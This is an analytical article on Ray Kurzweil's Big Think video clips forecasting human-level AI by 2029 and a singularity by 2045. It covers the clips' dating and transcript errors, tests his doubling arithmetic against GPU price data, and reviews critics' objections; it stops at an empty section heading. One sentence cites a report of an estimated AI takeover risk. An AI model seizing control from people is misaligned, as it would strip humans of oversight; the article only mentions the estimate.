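# Ray Kurzweil's Big Think interview clips on the singularity (2009–2014)

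## What was recorded, when, and who passed it on

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author who has published forecasts about computing since the 1980s. He became known for his reading machines, and *Ray Kurzweil*, a profile page on the website Big Think, credits him as principal inventor of the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and of the first program to recognise print in any typeface. His best-known books are *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), about the growth of information technology and where it leads, and *How to Create a Mind* (2012), a theory of how the brain thinks. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, where students work in teams on large social problems. He later joined Google, and the host of a Council on Foreign Relations event introduced him as a director of engineering there. Between 2009 and about 2014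 he recorded more than a dozen videos for Big Think, most of them one to five minutes long. In these clips he forecast human-level artificial intelligence (AI) by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045.

Big Think publishes video interviews with well-known people. Peter Hopkins and Victoria Brown founded it with backing from Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and it officially opened on 7 January 2008, according to E-Commerce Times. A New York Times profile of the same day, excerpted in NewPages' *Big Think*, described a plan to do for intellectuals what YouTube did for popular video. Tubefilter's *'Big Think' is the Slickest Site for Intellectual Vids* (2008) was less enthusiastic, and pointed out that other sites already offered such videos. World Bank's *Big thoughts on BigThink* describes the format as public intellectuals answering an interviewer whom the viewer never sees.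 In the main Kurzweil clip of 2009, the second answer opens with him denying that he looks only at the optimistic side. Somebody had presumably just put that to him, but the transcript omits the question.

That clip, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, runs for seven minutes and contains the definitions the other clips depend on. Kurzweil says that by 2020 computers will be powerful enough to simulate a human brain, but nobody will yet understand how the brain works. By 2029, he says, researchers will have finished reverse engineering it, meaning they will understand each region well enough to reproduce it in software. Machines will then have the full range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, along with what computers already do better, such as remembering billions of facts accurately. In the clips, "human-level AI" means all of this, so a program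 that outdid people at most intellectual work would still fall short if it lacked their emotional understanding.

Kurzweil puts the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. He expects machines at the human level to keep growing in power and begin improving their own software, so that by then the intelligence of "our human machine civilization" will have grown a billionfold. He gives no unit for this intelligence. He takes the word "singularity" from physics, where no observer can see past the event horizon of a black hole, and he thinks people today can similarly hardly picture what lies past 2045. He bases both dates on the view that information technology improves exponentially, with many measures doubling about once a year.

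Much of the rest of the clip is about danger. Kurzweil says his vision is not utopian. He calls the possibility of a terrorist re-engineering a virus an existential risk, and says he is working with the army on a rapid response system against it. He thinks technology has helped more than it has hurt and expects that to continue, but says there may be "painful episodes." Big Think's later write-ups included the dates but left out most of the warnings.

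### The clips by session

The recording dates matter because Kurzweil often counts forward from the day he is speaking. Viewers need the date to work out when the lifelike virtual reality he promised "in ten years" was due.

Three transcripts are dated 27 April 2009: the main clip, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil on Preparing For the Singularity*, and a clip in which Big Think asked Kurzweil about virtual reality. Three more almost certainly belong with them. In Big Think's *Biotechnology Will Stop Aging*, Kurzweil gives his age as 61 and says his health book *Transcend* came out that day, which fits the same week. The clips on nanotechnology and robotic blood cells have the same question-and-answer layout and appear next to it in Big Think's list. By that dating, Kurzweil expected lifelike virtual reality in about 2019 and gene treatments able to halt ageing between 2024 and 2029.

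The next batch followed Time's cover story of 21 February 2011, Lev Grossman's "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's series page *The Singularity Is Near* invited readers who had seen the "recent cover story" to hear the theories from Kurzweil himself. The blurb for Big Think's *The Top 3 Supplements for Surviving the Singularity* confirms the year, because it tells viewers to survive 34 more years, and 34 years before 2045 is 2011. The other clips from that spring are about the line between human and machine, sex after the two have merged, and schooling, which is the subject of Big Think's *Entrepreneurship*.

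The clips that promoted *How to Create a Mind* are harder to date. Big Think's *This Is Your Brain in the Cloud* calls the book new, and blogs were sharing the video by 20 February 2013. "Why Should We Create a Mind?" and the clip on the computer as assistant are undated. Both credit the same three producers. Big Think's *Latest Videos* lists them near an interview about John Eliot Gardiner's new book on Bach, which came out in late 2013. This suggests that Big Think published them around then, though Kurzweil may have recorded them earlier. A clip on learning by doing shares two of the producers and probably comes from the same period. In another clip, which Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil* lists without a date, Kurzweil predicts three-dimensional virtual worlds "in 10 years", so the year he meant is unknown.

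| Session | Clip | Date | Listed length | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Explains the Coming Singularity | 27 April 2009 | 7 min | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 |
| | Preparing for the Singularity | 27 April 2009 | 1 min | Learn how to learn, because knowledge doubles yearly and trades go out of date |
| | Virtual reality | 27 April 2009 | 4 min | Near-lifelike worlds through eyeglasses in 10 years, from inside the nervous system in 20 to 25 |
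| | Nanotechnology | Probably the same day | 3 min | Desktop factories will build clothes, meals and housing parts from emailed files |
| | Robotic blood cells | Probably the same day | 5 min | Biotechnology, then blood-cell-sized robots, will end disease as we know it |
| | Biotechnology Will Stop Aging | Probably the same day | 5 min | Gene reprogramming in 15 to 20 years will slow, stop and reverse ageing |
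| 2011 | Human and machine | Spring 2011 | 1 min | People will accept some non-biological entities as conscious, and the line between human and machine will blur |
| | Sex after the merger | Spring 2011 | 1 min | Reproduction will no longer be a biological necessity |
| | Top 3 Supplements | Spring 2011 | None | Coenzyme Q10, phosphatidylcholine and vitamin D are his first choices for living until 2045 |
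| | Entrepreneurship | Spring 2011 | 1 min | Schools should teach through projects, since phones hold the facts |
| | Six epochs | Online by 12 October 2011 | 1 min | Information evolves in six stages, and the fifth merges technology with human intelligence |
| Book period | Your Brain in the Cloud | Online by 20 February 2013 | None | Links to the cloud will add to the brain's 300 million pattern recognisers |
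| | Why Should We Create a Mind? | Undated, perhaps late 2013 | 2 min | Understanding the brain will help to repair it, to build better AI and to explain ourselves |
| | Computer as assistant | Undated, perhaps late 2013 | 3 min | Search engines will read for meaning and answer before the user asks |
| | Learning by doing | Undated | None | Rote learning is obsolete, and students should attack real problems |
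| Unknown | Virtual reality in ten years | Undated | None | Eyeglasses will beam lifelike virtual worlds onto the retina |

The "pattern recognisers" are the repeated units that, in Kurzweil's theory, make up the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain.

### Errors and cuts in the transcripts

The transcripts contain many mishearings, so anyone quoting the clips should check the text against the audio. The main clip's transcript has "Bill Joyce" for Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose Wired article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and "promise versus parallel" for "promise versus peril". Elsewhere, "narrow AI", meaning software that does one kind of task, becomes "narrow way eye", and a neural implant for Parkinson's disease becomes a "New Orleans Plant".

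Most of these errors are harmless once a reader has spotted them, but a few affect the substance. In the sentence that separates the singularity from human-level AI, the transcript has "human model and intelligence on a machine", where Kurzweil must have said something like "human-level intelligence in a machine". In the clip on robotic blood cells, the transcriber ran several figures together, so the transcript seems to give a life expectancy for "23,000 years ago". Kurzweil probably meant that life expectancy was 23 years a thousand years ago and 37 years two centuries ago. The second figure matches the 37 he gives for 1800 in the main clip.

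Big Think's editors also cut his answers. In a longer text of his 2011 reply about human and machine, he predicts that people will accept non-biological entities as conscious "in a few decades". The one-minute version includes the prediction but omits the timeframe and his discussion of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The missing deadline seems to be due to the editing, though a critic who had only the short version might fairly complain about it.

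### How the clips spread

The best-documented case of copying began inside Big Think. On 12 October 2011 the site published a post by Daniel Honan on Kurzweil's six epochs. Big Think headed it "Sponsored by" and attached it to its coverage of the Nantucket Project, a gathering of executives, scientists and artists on Nantucket. The post's one-minute video was new, but Honan took the forecasts below it from earlier material without giving dates for the sources. The sentences about 2020 and 2029 came from the April 2009 transcript, including its slip "we won't be finish yet", and the remark that human and machine will be "all mixed up" came from the spring 2011 clip.

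Other sites then copied the post. A personal blog ran most of it the same month as *Ray Kurzweil* (2011), and an online archive of press coverage kept the whole text as Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil* (2011). In January 2013, another blogger paired it with a short film by the futurist Jason Silva in *Jason Silva and the Six Epochs of Evolution* (2013). All three copies still contain the phrase "be finish yet". A search for the 2029 forecast therefore turns up what look like several statements from 2011 and 2013, but all of them come from one answer Kurzweil gave in April 2009.

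Futurist organisations shared individual clips. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that favours improving humans through technology, posted the human-and-machine clip on 20 March 2012 as *After the Singularity, We'll All Be Robots*. Four months later it posted *The Top 3 Supplements for Surviving until the Singularity*, in which somebody had changed "34 more years" to "until 2045". The Lifeboat Foundation, which campaigns on threats to human survival, shared "Your Brain in the Cloud". Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil* reproduces Big Think's standard promotional text and does not describe the video's argument.

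Bloggers discussed that clip in a little more depth. *Ray Kurzweil* (2013), a post on a University of Maryland computer science site, has two sentences on whether the technology would bring greater intelligence or "the thought police". The technology blog 33rd Square (2013) quoted the interview at length, and a reader replied that the vision put the cart before the horse and that "freedom comes from within".

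These reposts show that the clips were easy to find and that people already interested in such ideas shared them. None of the reposts is a book or journal article. They offer very little evidence about whether the clips persuaded anyone. The reader at 33rd Square was unconvinced, and a commenter on the January 2013 blog post liked the mix of philosophy and science but wanted to hear more about ethics. Neither mentioned changing their mind.

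Big Think was close to Kurzweil's circle. Apparently in the summer of 2012, it carried a post by someone attending Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. The writer had watched Kurzweil's film of *The Singularity Is Near* there and discussed it with him. The connection became commercial in 2015, when Big Think reissued two of his clips with notices promoting Exponential Finance, a conference where he was a speaker. Singularity University produced the conference with the broadcaster CNBC, in New York on 2 and 3 June.

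One of the 2015 items has a new introduction, about computers that could scale up human comprehension, but it reuses Kurzweil's words from the older clip on the computer as assistant. Its transcript begins halfway through the earlier one, at "So that's where we're headed", and is identical from there to the end. Kurzweil remarks that Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the best human players at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, would do worse than a person if it read a single page, and adds "as I said", but the passage where he first said it was cut. The video includes the 2029 date, but because the footage is older, it is not evidence that he restated the date in 2015.

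The second reissue, Big Think's *Your Brain in the Cloud*, is also shorter than the original. In the version that 33rd Square quoted in 2013, Kurzweil says he is working on artificial systems modelled on the neocortex, and concedes that the earlier ones he helped to pioneer "only had a few levels" of the hierarchy he finds in the brain. The 2015 transcript starts after this, so it includes the promise of a billion extra pattern recognisers but omits the one sentence about how far the existing technology fell short.

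### The clips beside his larger outlets

Neither Big Think's pages nor the reposts give a view count for any of the clips, so their audience size is unknown. The TED website has listed 3,038,440 views for Kurzweil's talk on the growth of computing, *The accelerating power of technology* (2005), and 3,830,565 for *Get ready for hybrid thinking* (2014), in which he presents the idea of "Your Brain in the Cloud" a year after the clip. The two talks total nearly 6.9 million plays, though one person may account for several.

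The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) treated Time's cover article on the singularity as the moment a fringe topic became mainstream. Grossman's article was friendly but not credulous. Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* reproduces passages in which Grossman calls the singularity preposterous on its face but worth "sober, careful evaluation", and grants that the ideas might one day look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland. He also retells Kurzweil's comparison between a mobile phone and the computer Kurzweil used as a student at MIT, which viewers of the main clip had heard in 2009.

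Kurzweil used the same material nearly everywhere. Eleven weeks after the April 2009 session, he opened an interview for the Computer History Museum (2009) with the exponential growth of information technology, and in a public radio interview from WNYC Studios he defined the singularity by the same billionfold increase by 2045. A magazine profile of May 2009, *I, Robot* (2009), reported that he gave 70 speeches a year for $30,000 each and complained that he had been giving "the same spiel" for years. He also reused examples. Phosphatidylcholine, a supplement he takes to keep his cell membranes young, appears in the 2009 clip on ageing, the 2011 list of supplements and the clip on the computer as assistant. The clips are short extracts from a case he had made at length in *The Singularity Is Near*, and most of his critics targeted his books and talks.

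## The argument from exponential growth to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's case for both dates fits into his first answer in the April 2009 clip. Its steps are:

1. Information technology doubles in power about once a year, and the doubling time is getting shorter.
2. Computers will therefore have the power to simulate a brain by 2020.
3. Reverse engineering the brain will supply the software for human-level AI by 2029.
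4. Machines with that software will improve their own design.
5. The billionfold gain will follow by 2045.

The first two steps concern hardware, and anyone can check them against a list of chips and prices. The third moves from hardware to intelligence. To support it, Kurzweil tells Big Think that researchers have already reverse engineered the cerebellum, which he credits with forming skills, and parts of the cortex. He offers little support for the last two steps beyond the claim that exponential growth will continue.

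### The law of accelerating returns

The clip does not explain why the doubling should continue. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) had argued eight years earlier that advances in technology lead to further advances in two ways. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and as computing becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it.

Progress in any single method of computing follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one such curve, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. But he argued that engineers look harder for a new method as the old one nears its limit, so growth as a whole continues. He counted five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional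 circuits to come next.

Kurzweil measured progress in computing by price-performance, the amount of computation one unit of money buys. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Next he adds N, the world's spending on computing, and lets it grow exponentially as well. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N × V, so dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil calls this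 double exponential growth. (His algebra slips here. The solution he writes down has t² in the exponent, so its growth rate rises in a straight line and not exponentially. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential, so the slip does not affect his forecasts.)

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. However, it is not conservative if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Knowledge can then keep accumulating while growth slows, and the model has no term for this.

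To get a date from the growth of computing power, Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023. He admits the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude, but says this would move the date by only a few years. A thousandfold error would move the date by ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by twenty if it doubles every two years.

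### The doubling sums

In the clip, Kurzweil says information technologies will be a million times more powerful within 20 years and a billion times more powerful in 25. Doubling every year gives about a millionfold gain in 20 years (2^20 is 1,048,576), but only about a 34-millionfold gain in 25. A billionfold gain takes almost 30 doublings, so reaching it in 25 years would require doubling about every 10 months on average.

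He does say that the growth is speeding up, which could in principle cover the gap. If the first 20 years bring a millionfold gain, though, the last five must bring a thousandfold, with a doubling every six months. His own curve is not that steep. The 2001 essay gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Starting from 2009, this formula yields about a two-millionfold gain after 20 years and 140-millionfold after 25. It reaches a billion in 2036. The clip's "billion" therefore seems to be the 25-year figure rounded up by a factor of seven.

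The example he uses as proof implies a slower rate. He says that a mobile phone is a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the computer he shared as a student at MIT, a billionfold gain in price-performance. He was a student in the late 1960s, so that gain took about 40 years, an average doubling time of 16 months. At that rate, price-performance would improve a little over 400,000-fold in 25 years, less than 1/2,000 of the billionfold gain he promises a moment earlier.

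The effect on 2045 is relatively small. A billionfold gain in the 36 years from 2009 to 2045 needs a doubling time of about 14 months. With a doubling time of 16 months, the gain arrives in 2049. This assumes that the count starts in 2009 and that intelligence grows in step with computing power, neither of which Kurzweil specifies. If the count starts with human-level AI in 2029, intelligence has to double about every six and a half months to reach a billionfold gain by 2045.

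### What a dollar of computing has bought since 2009

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, released from 2007 to 2025. Their performance per dollar rose by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, and by 31.3% a year for the more precise 32-bit arithmetic, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, used buyers' actual spending on AI chips from 2023 to 2025 and found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years.

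The table applies each rate to the 17 years from 2009 to 2026 and to Kurzweil's 25 years, as if it had held throughout.

| Rate | Doubling time | Gain, 2009–2026 | Gain over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's billionfold in 25 years | 10 months | 1.3 million | 1 billion |
| Kurzweil's yearly doubling | 12 months | 131,000 | 34 million |
| Kurzweil's student-days example | 16 months | 6,700 | 420,000 |
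| Epoch AI, AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 years | 880 | 21,000 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 years | 340 | 5,200 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 100 | 900 |

On the 16-bit figure, hardware fell short of yearly doubling by a factor of almost 400. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, which slightly understates the gain. They also left out 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips support and AI developers increasingly use. On the NVIDIA B300, the newest chip in their data, 4-bit arithmetic runs about six times as fast as 16-bit, but neither counting this speedup nor adjusting for inflation comes close to closing the gap.

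A comparison of individual chips gives a similar result. Based on Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Doubling every year for nine years would have made it 512 times as cost-effective.

The same data allow a rough test of the brain forecast. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on an average mix of AI chips bought about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second. Kurzweil expected 2 × 10^16 for that price, about 230 times more, and at Epoch AI's rate of growth $1,000 would not buy that much until the late 2030s. In the clip, however, he names no price. The forecast looks much better if he meant any computer at any cost, since a single B300 performs 1.4 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second. It also looks better on his later estimates. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, put the requirement for a brain between 10^14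 and 10^16, and $1,000 now buys roughly the lower figure. No one knows how a 16-bit operation compares with one "calculation" in a brain.

Kurzweil was right that growth would outlast the old way of improving chips. From 2017, NVIDIA added circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic used in AI, which helped keep performance rising quickly. But the data contradict the acceleration he described. His doubling times fell from three years to two to one, whereas the doubling time for AI chips has since been back at around two years.

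### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Data on training compute, the total arithmetic used to make a model, also seem to favour Kurzweil. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is faster than any growth rate in the clip.

Most of that growth came from higher spending. The cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year and the computation each dollar bought rose about 1.5-fold, which together give roughly the fivefold total. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for around three-quarters of the growth. This split is approximate because the periods do not match exactly, but Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion for the period since 2010, during which training compute grew 4.4-fold a year. Separately, Epoch AI attributed about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models to developers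 using more chips.

The distinction matters because budgets may run out before ideas do. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had risen more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, but still projected training runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. If the cost of a $1 billion run grew 3.5-fold every year, it would reach about $276 trillion after a decade, more than the world economy produces in a year.

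Kurzweil's model does include spending, as the variable N, but spending is supposed to make price-performance improve faster and faster, and so far it has not clearly done so. The best evidence for him is a recent Epoch AI finding that price-performance barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But one product generation is too little evidence to show that the trend has changed.

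### Lanier on the choice of milestones

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, had challenged the trend itself nine years before the clip, in response to a slide show Kurzweil gave in Atlanta. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier wrote that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions, and "prove" that space exploration was winding down.

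In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that the exponential trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier could name a calculating device from 1901 that beat one from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because price and speed are measurable and nobody has to decide which machines count as milestones.

Lanier had also objected to another of Kurzweil's charts, a curve that ran from the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, to modern technology, as though these were events of the same kind. Different people could choose different events for such a chart. In his 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil partly conceded the point. He said it was invalid to extend his plot of evolutionary and technological milestones into the future, and that the plot shows only that the changes have sped up. The dates therefore have to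 rest on the computing data.

Lanier's second argument was that real exponential trends stop. His example was dinosaurs, which probably grew larger in a kind of arms race but never grew large enough to touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that greater size is not always an advantage, whereas better price-performance always is. That gives people a reason to keep looking for cheaper computing, but it does not guarantee that they will find it every year.

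Lanier treats the third argument more briefly, but it is the most damaging to Kurzweil's case. He wrote that computers were getting bigger and faster, but that this did not mean computer science was improving exponentially. Kurzweil insisted that software was improving exponentially too, and pointed to speech recognition: a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, and one with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2001. But he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. From 2001 to 2029 that comes to a 25-fold gain, against more than 250-millionfold for hardware that doubles yearly. By his own numbers, ordinary programming would not produce human-level AI by 2029. He therefore needed the brain as a source of methods, and expected the software around 2030, a decade after the hardware.

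Software has done better than either of them suggested, at least by one measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models. Chips improved about 1.5-fold a year, so a factor of three to seven must have come from elsewhere. Much of it presumably came from better software, though thinner profit margins could also have contributed. But the falling price of a given result doesn't measure how quickly programs become able to do new things.

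### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the third step in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. They were responding to Kurzweil's published work, though Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that they cited only the 2001 essay and did not seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. The blogger Al Fin quoted both sides at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

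Allen and Greaves first question the trend, writing that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such extrapolations "work until they don't." Kurzweil replies with an analogy from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thinks the same is true of individual inventors and technology as a whole. But nobody has derived a yearly doubling from the behaviour of engineers in the way physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from its molecules. The doubling time has also changed.

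Allen and Greaves mainly argue that running today's programs faster will not make them intelligent, and that better programs require a scientific understanding of how people think. According to the longer extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they hold that this understanding does not grow exponentially. Insights come irregularly, and new theories sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought they knew. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. This is the "complexity brake", a kind of slowdown that Kurzweil's model leaves out.

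AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways around the problem that the argument has to rule out: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Kurzweil rules out the second himself, saying that Allen has misread him and that he never proposed simulating a whole brain without understanding how it processes information. The economist Robin Hanson quoted this passage in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, "ems" being emulated minds. The clarification also makes Kurzweil's position more vulnerable, because if a brain can't be copied without being understood, the 2029 date depends on neuroscientists making the discoveries that Allen and Greaves expect to come slowly.

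Kurzweil's best reply to Allen and Greaves, who had treated every neural circuit as unique, is that there is less to discover than they think. He argues that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information once repetition is removed, so the brain's 100 trillion connections must come from a much smaller number of repeated patterns. However, the length of a set of instructions is a poor guide to how long scientists will need to work out what the instructions do, because even a short program can be very hard to understand from its output.

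Both sides were arguing mainly about how soon scientists would understand the brain, but AI has since advanced mostly by another route. Epoch AI describes recent progress as "dominated by scale", meaning more computation, power and data, and developers did not wait for a finished theory of cognition. This weakens Allen and Greaves's claim that deep understanding has to come first. It also makes progress towards human-level AI weak evidence for the reasoning in the clip, which relies on reverse engineering the brain to get the software. Kurzweil had been more careful in 2001, when he made two points to Lanier that the clip omits. He said that reverse engineering was not the only route, and that self-organising methods such as neural networks could produce complex behaviour their designers had not planned.

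### Thinkism and the single turning point

In a 2008 essay called "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, objected to the fourth step. Kelly used the word to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that scientists also need experiments, and that greater intelligence doesn't shorten the time that living cells and clinical trials take to produce results.

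Kurzweil's 2001 essay is open to this objection. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and concludes that for them "one year would be like a millennium." In medicine that seems plainly wrong, unless they can replace most of their experiments with simulations. The objection is weaker against what he says in the clip, where the machines improve their own software, because testing a program is usually much quicker than testing a drug. Even so, large training runs take time and money, so the machines' speed of thought would not be the only limit on how fast they improve.

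Kelly had earlier questioned whether an exponential curve has a turning point. It has the same shape everywhere, so people at any point on it could believe that the dramatic part is just ahead. Kurzweil agreed about the mathematics and accepted that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but said that the effect on the world changes. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked the same on a logarithmic chart but affected nearly everybody. On this account, 2045 is a threshold Kurzweil picked on a smooth curve, and somebody with a different idea of what counts as transformative could pick another year.

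After IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, Big Think published *The Singularity and Its Discontents*, in which the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe challenges the predicted turning point. He responds to the general idea of a singularity rather than to a particular clip. Wolpe says that physicists once expected a grand unified theory but instead found dark matter and other puzzles. He calls this "complexity fallout" and expects many separate moments of change rather than one convergence.

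Kurzweil had already conceded that the singularity is not a single event, so he and Wolpe are closer on this than the article suggests. They still disagree about how advances in different fields affect one another. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says the singularity depends on many technologies reinforcing one another, while Wolpe expects each advance to create more work for the next. Wolpe's argument is close to Allen and Greaves's brake, extended from neuroscience to science in general, and he supports it with an example but no measurements. It gives some reason to doubt a fixed date such as 2045, but much less reason to doubt that the changes will be large, which Wolpe does not deny.

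## The claims about brains, consciousness and merging with machines

In the clips that promoted *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil argues that the neocortex repeats one design. Because the neocortex makes up most of the brain, this would make the brain easier to reverse engineer. He estimates that each person's neocortex has 300 million pattern recognisers. He told Fortune's O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that each one is a module of about 100 neurons and that all of them run the same algorithm. He acknowledged that this goes against much of neuroscience, where researchers tend to assume that different regions work differently.

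*Mind Out*, Berfrois' extract from the philosopher Colin McGinn's review of the book, explains the theory with the example of reading. When someone sees the letter "A", low-level recognisers respond to the crossbar and the two slanting lines. A recogniser above them combines these into "A", and a higher one combines letters into "APPLE". After "APPL", the recogniser for "E" responds to less evidence than usual, which is why people can read a smudged word. In the part of the 2013 clip that 33rd Square quoted, Kurzweil puts the beauty of an Emily Dickinson poem near the top of the hierarchy and calls the neocortex "a metaphor machine".

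In "Your Brain in the Cloud", Kurzweil says that people build this hierarchy themselves, starting at birth or even earlier, as the recognisers connect to one another. But people never get more than 300 million recognisers, and he told O'Keefe that adults have used up theirs and must forget things to learn anything substantial.

### Borrowing a billion more

His solution is to rent extra capacity from the cloud. A phone already sends searches and translations to distant computers, and Kurzweil wants to put similar "gateways" in the brain so that a person who needs another billion pattern recognisers can get them the same way. The clip doesn't cover how the gateways would get into the brain. In the Fortune interview, he says that in the 2030s people will put computerised devices the size of blood cells into their bloodstream, and that these will enter the brain and connect it wirelessly to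 the cloud. He gave a slightly later range, the 2030s and 2040s, in a late 2012 television interview, according to the host's account in Scientific American, *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*.

Kurzweil does not explain in the clip or the Fortune interview how a device would read what a recogniser has detected, or how a recogniser in a data centre would join a hierarchy that a person has spent decades building. He did tell the television host that an artificial neocortex needs an education and would behave like a newborn without one. The borrowed recognisers would need an education too, presumably from somebody other than the user.

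He expects a great deal from the extra capacity because, he says, the added quantity of neocortex in *Homo sapiens* made language, art and science possible. That is only one case, and other things about human beings changed as well. The clip's example is also smaller than his other forecasts. Adding a billion recognisers to the existing 300 million would give a person a little over four times as many, whereas a billionfold gain, counted the same way, would require 300 million billion.

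### Is thinking pattern recognition?

The philosopher Edward Feser pointed out in First Things' *Kurzweil's Phantasms* that the basic idea was not new. The psychologist Gary Marcus attacked the book in The New Yorker, in "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind", and soon afterwards discussed it with Danaylov (2012) in *Gary Marcus on AI*. According to Danaylov's later summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Gary Marcus on AI*, Marcus holds that intelligence is more than matching patterns and that the mind is a "kluge", a messy patchwork left by evolution. If Marcus is right, researchers who thoroughly understood one module would still have many other mechanisms to work out, and 2029 looks much less likely.

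McGinn thought that pattern recognition might account for perception but not for abstract thought, a criticism that Big Think itself reported in *Why True AI Sits on a Far Distant Shore*. A person can wonder whether to change jobs, for example, with nothing in front of them to recognise. Kurzweil can answer that the higher recognisers deal with concepts, but then "pattern" covers almost anything a mind might do, and the theory explains less. More recent evidence favours his view more, because AI systems that learn patterns from data have done a lot of abstract work. The AI researcher Paul Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results they produced in about a month, in an interview reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Those systems aren't copies of the neocortex, though, so their success doesn't show that brains work as Kurzweil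 says.

McGinn also objected to the vocabulary. In a passage quoted in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (2013), he complained that even sober textbooks describe parts of the brain as processing information and sending signals. He thought only people do such things, so anyone who says that a neuron recognises a letter is imagining a little person, a homunculus, inside the head. The Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert, who liked the review's verdict on Kurzweil, disputed this point in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Herbert wrote that groups of neurons do recognise things, and that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight, but McGinn replied that the bird flies, not its wings.

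This dispute matters little for the 2029 forecast, because engineers who want a machine to read as well as a person don't have to settle whether its parts "recognise" anything. The dispute matters more for machine consciousness. McGinn holds that information is always information to some conscious agent. If he is right, processing information can't be what makes a machine conscious.

### How complicated the brain is

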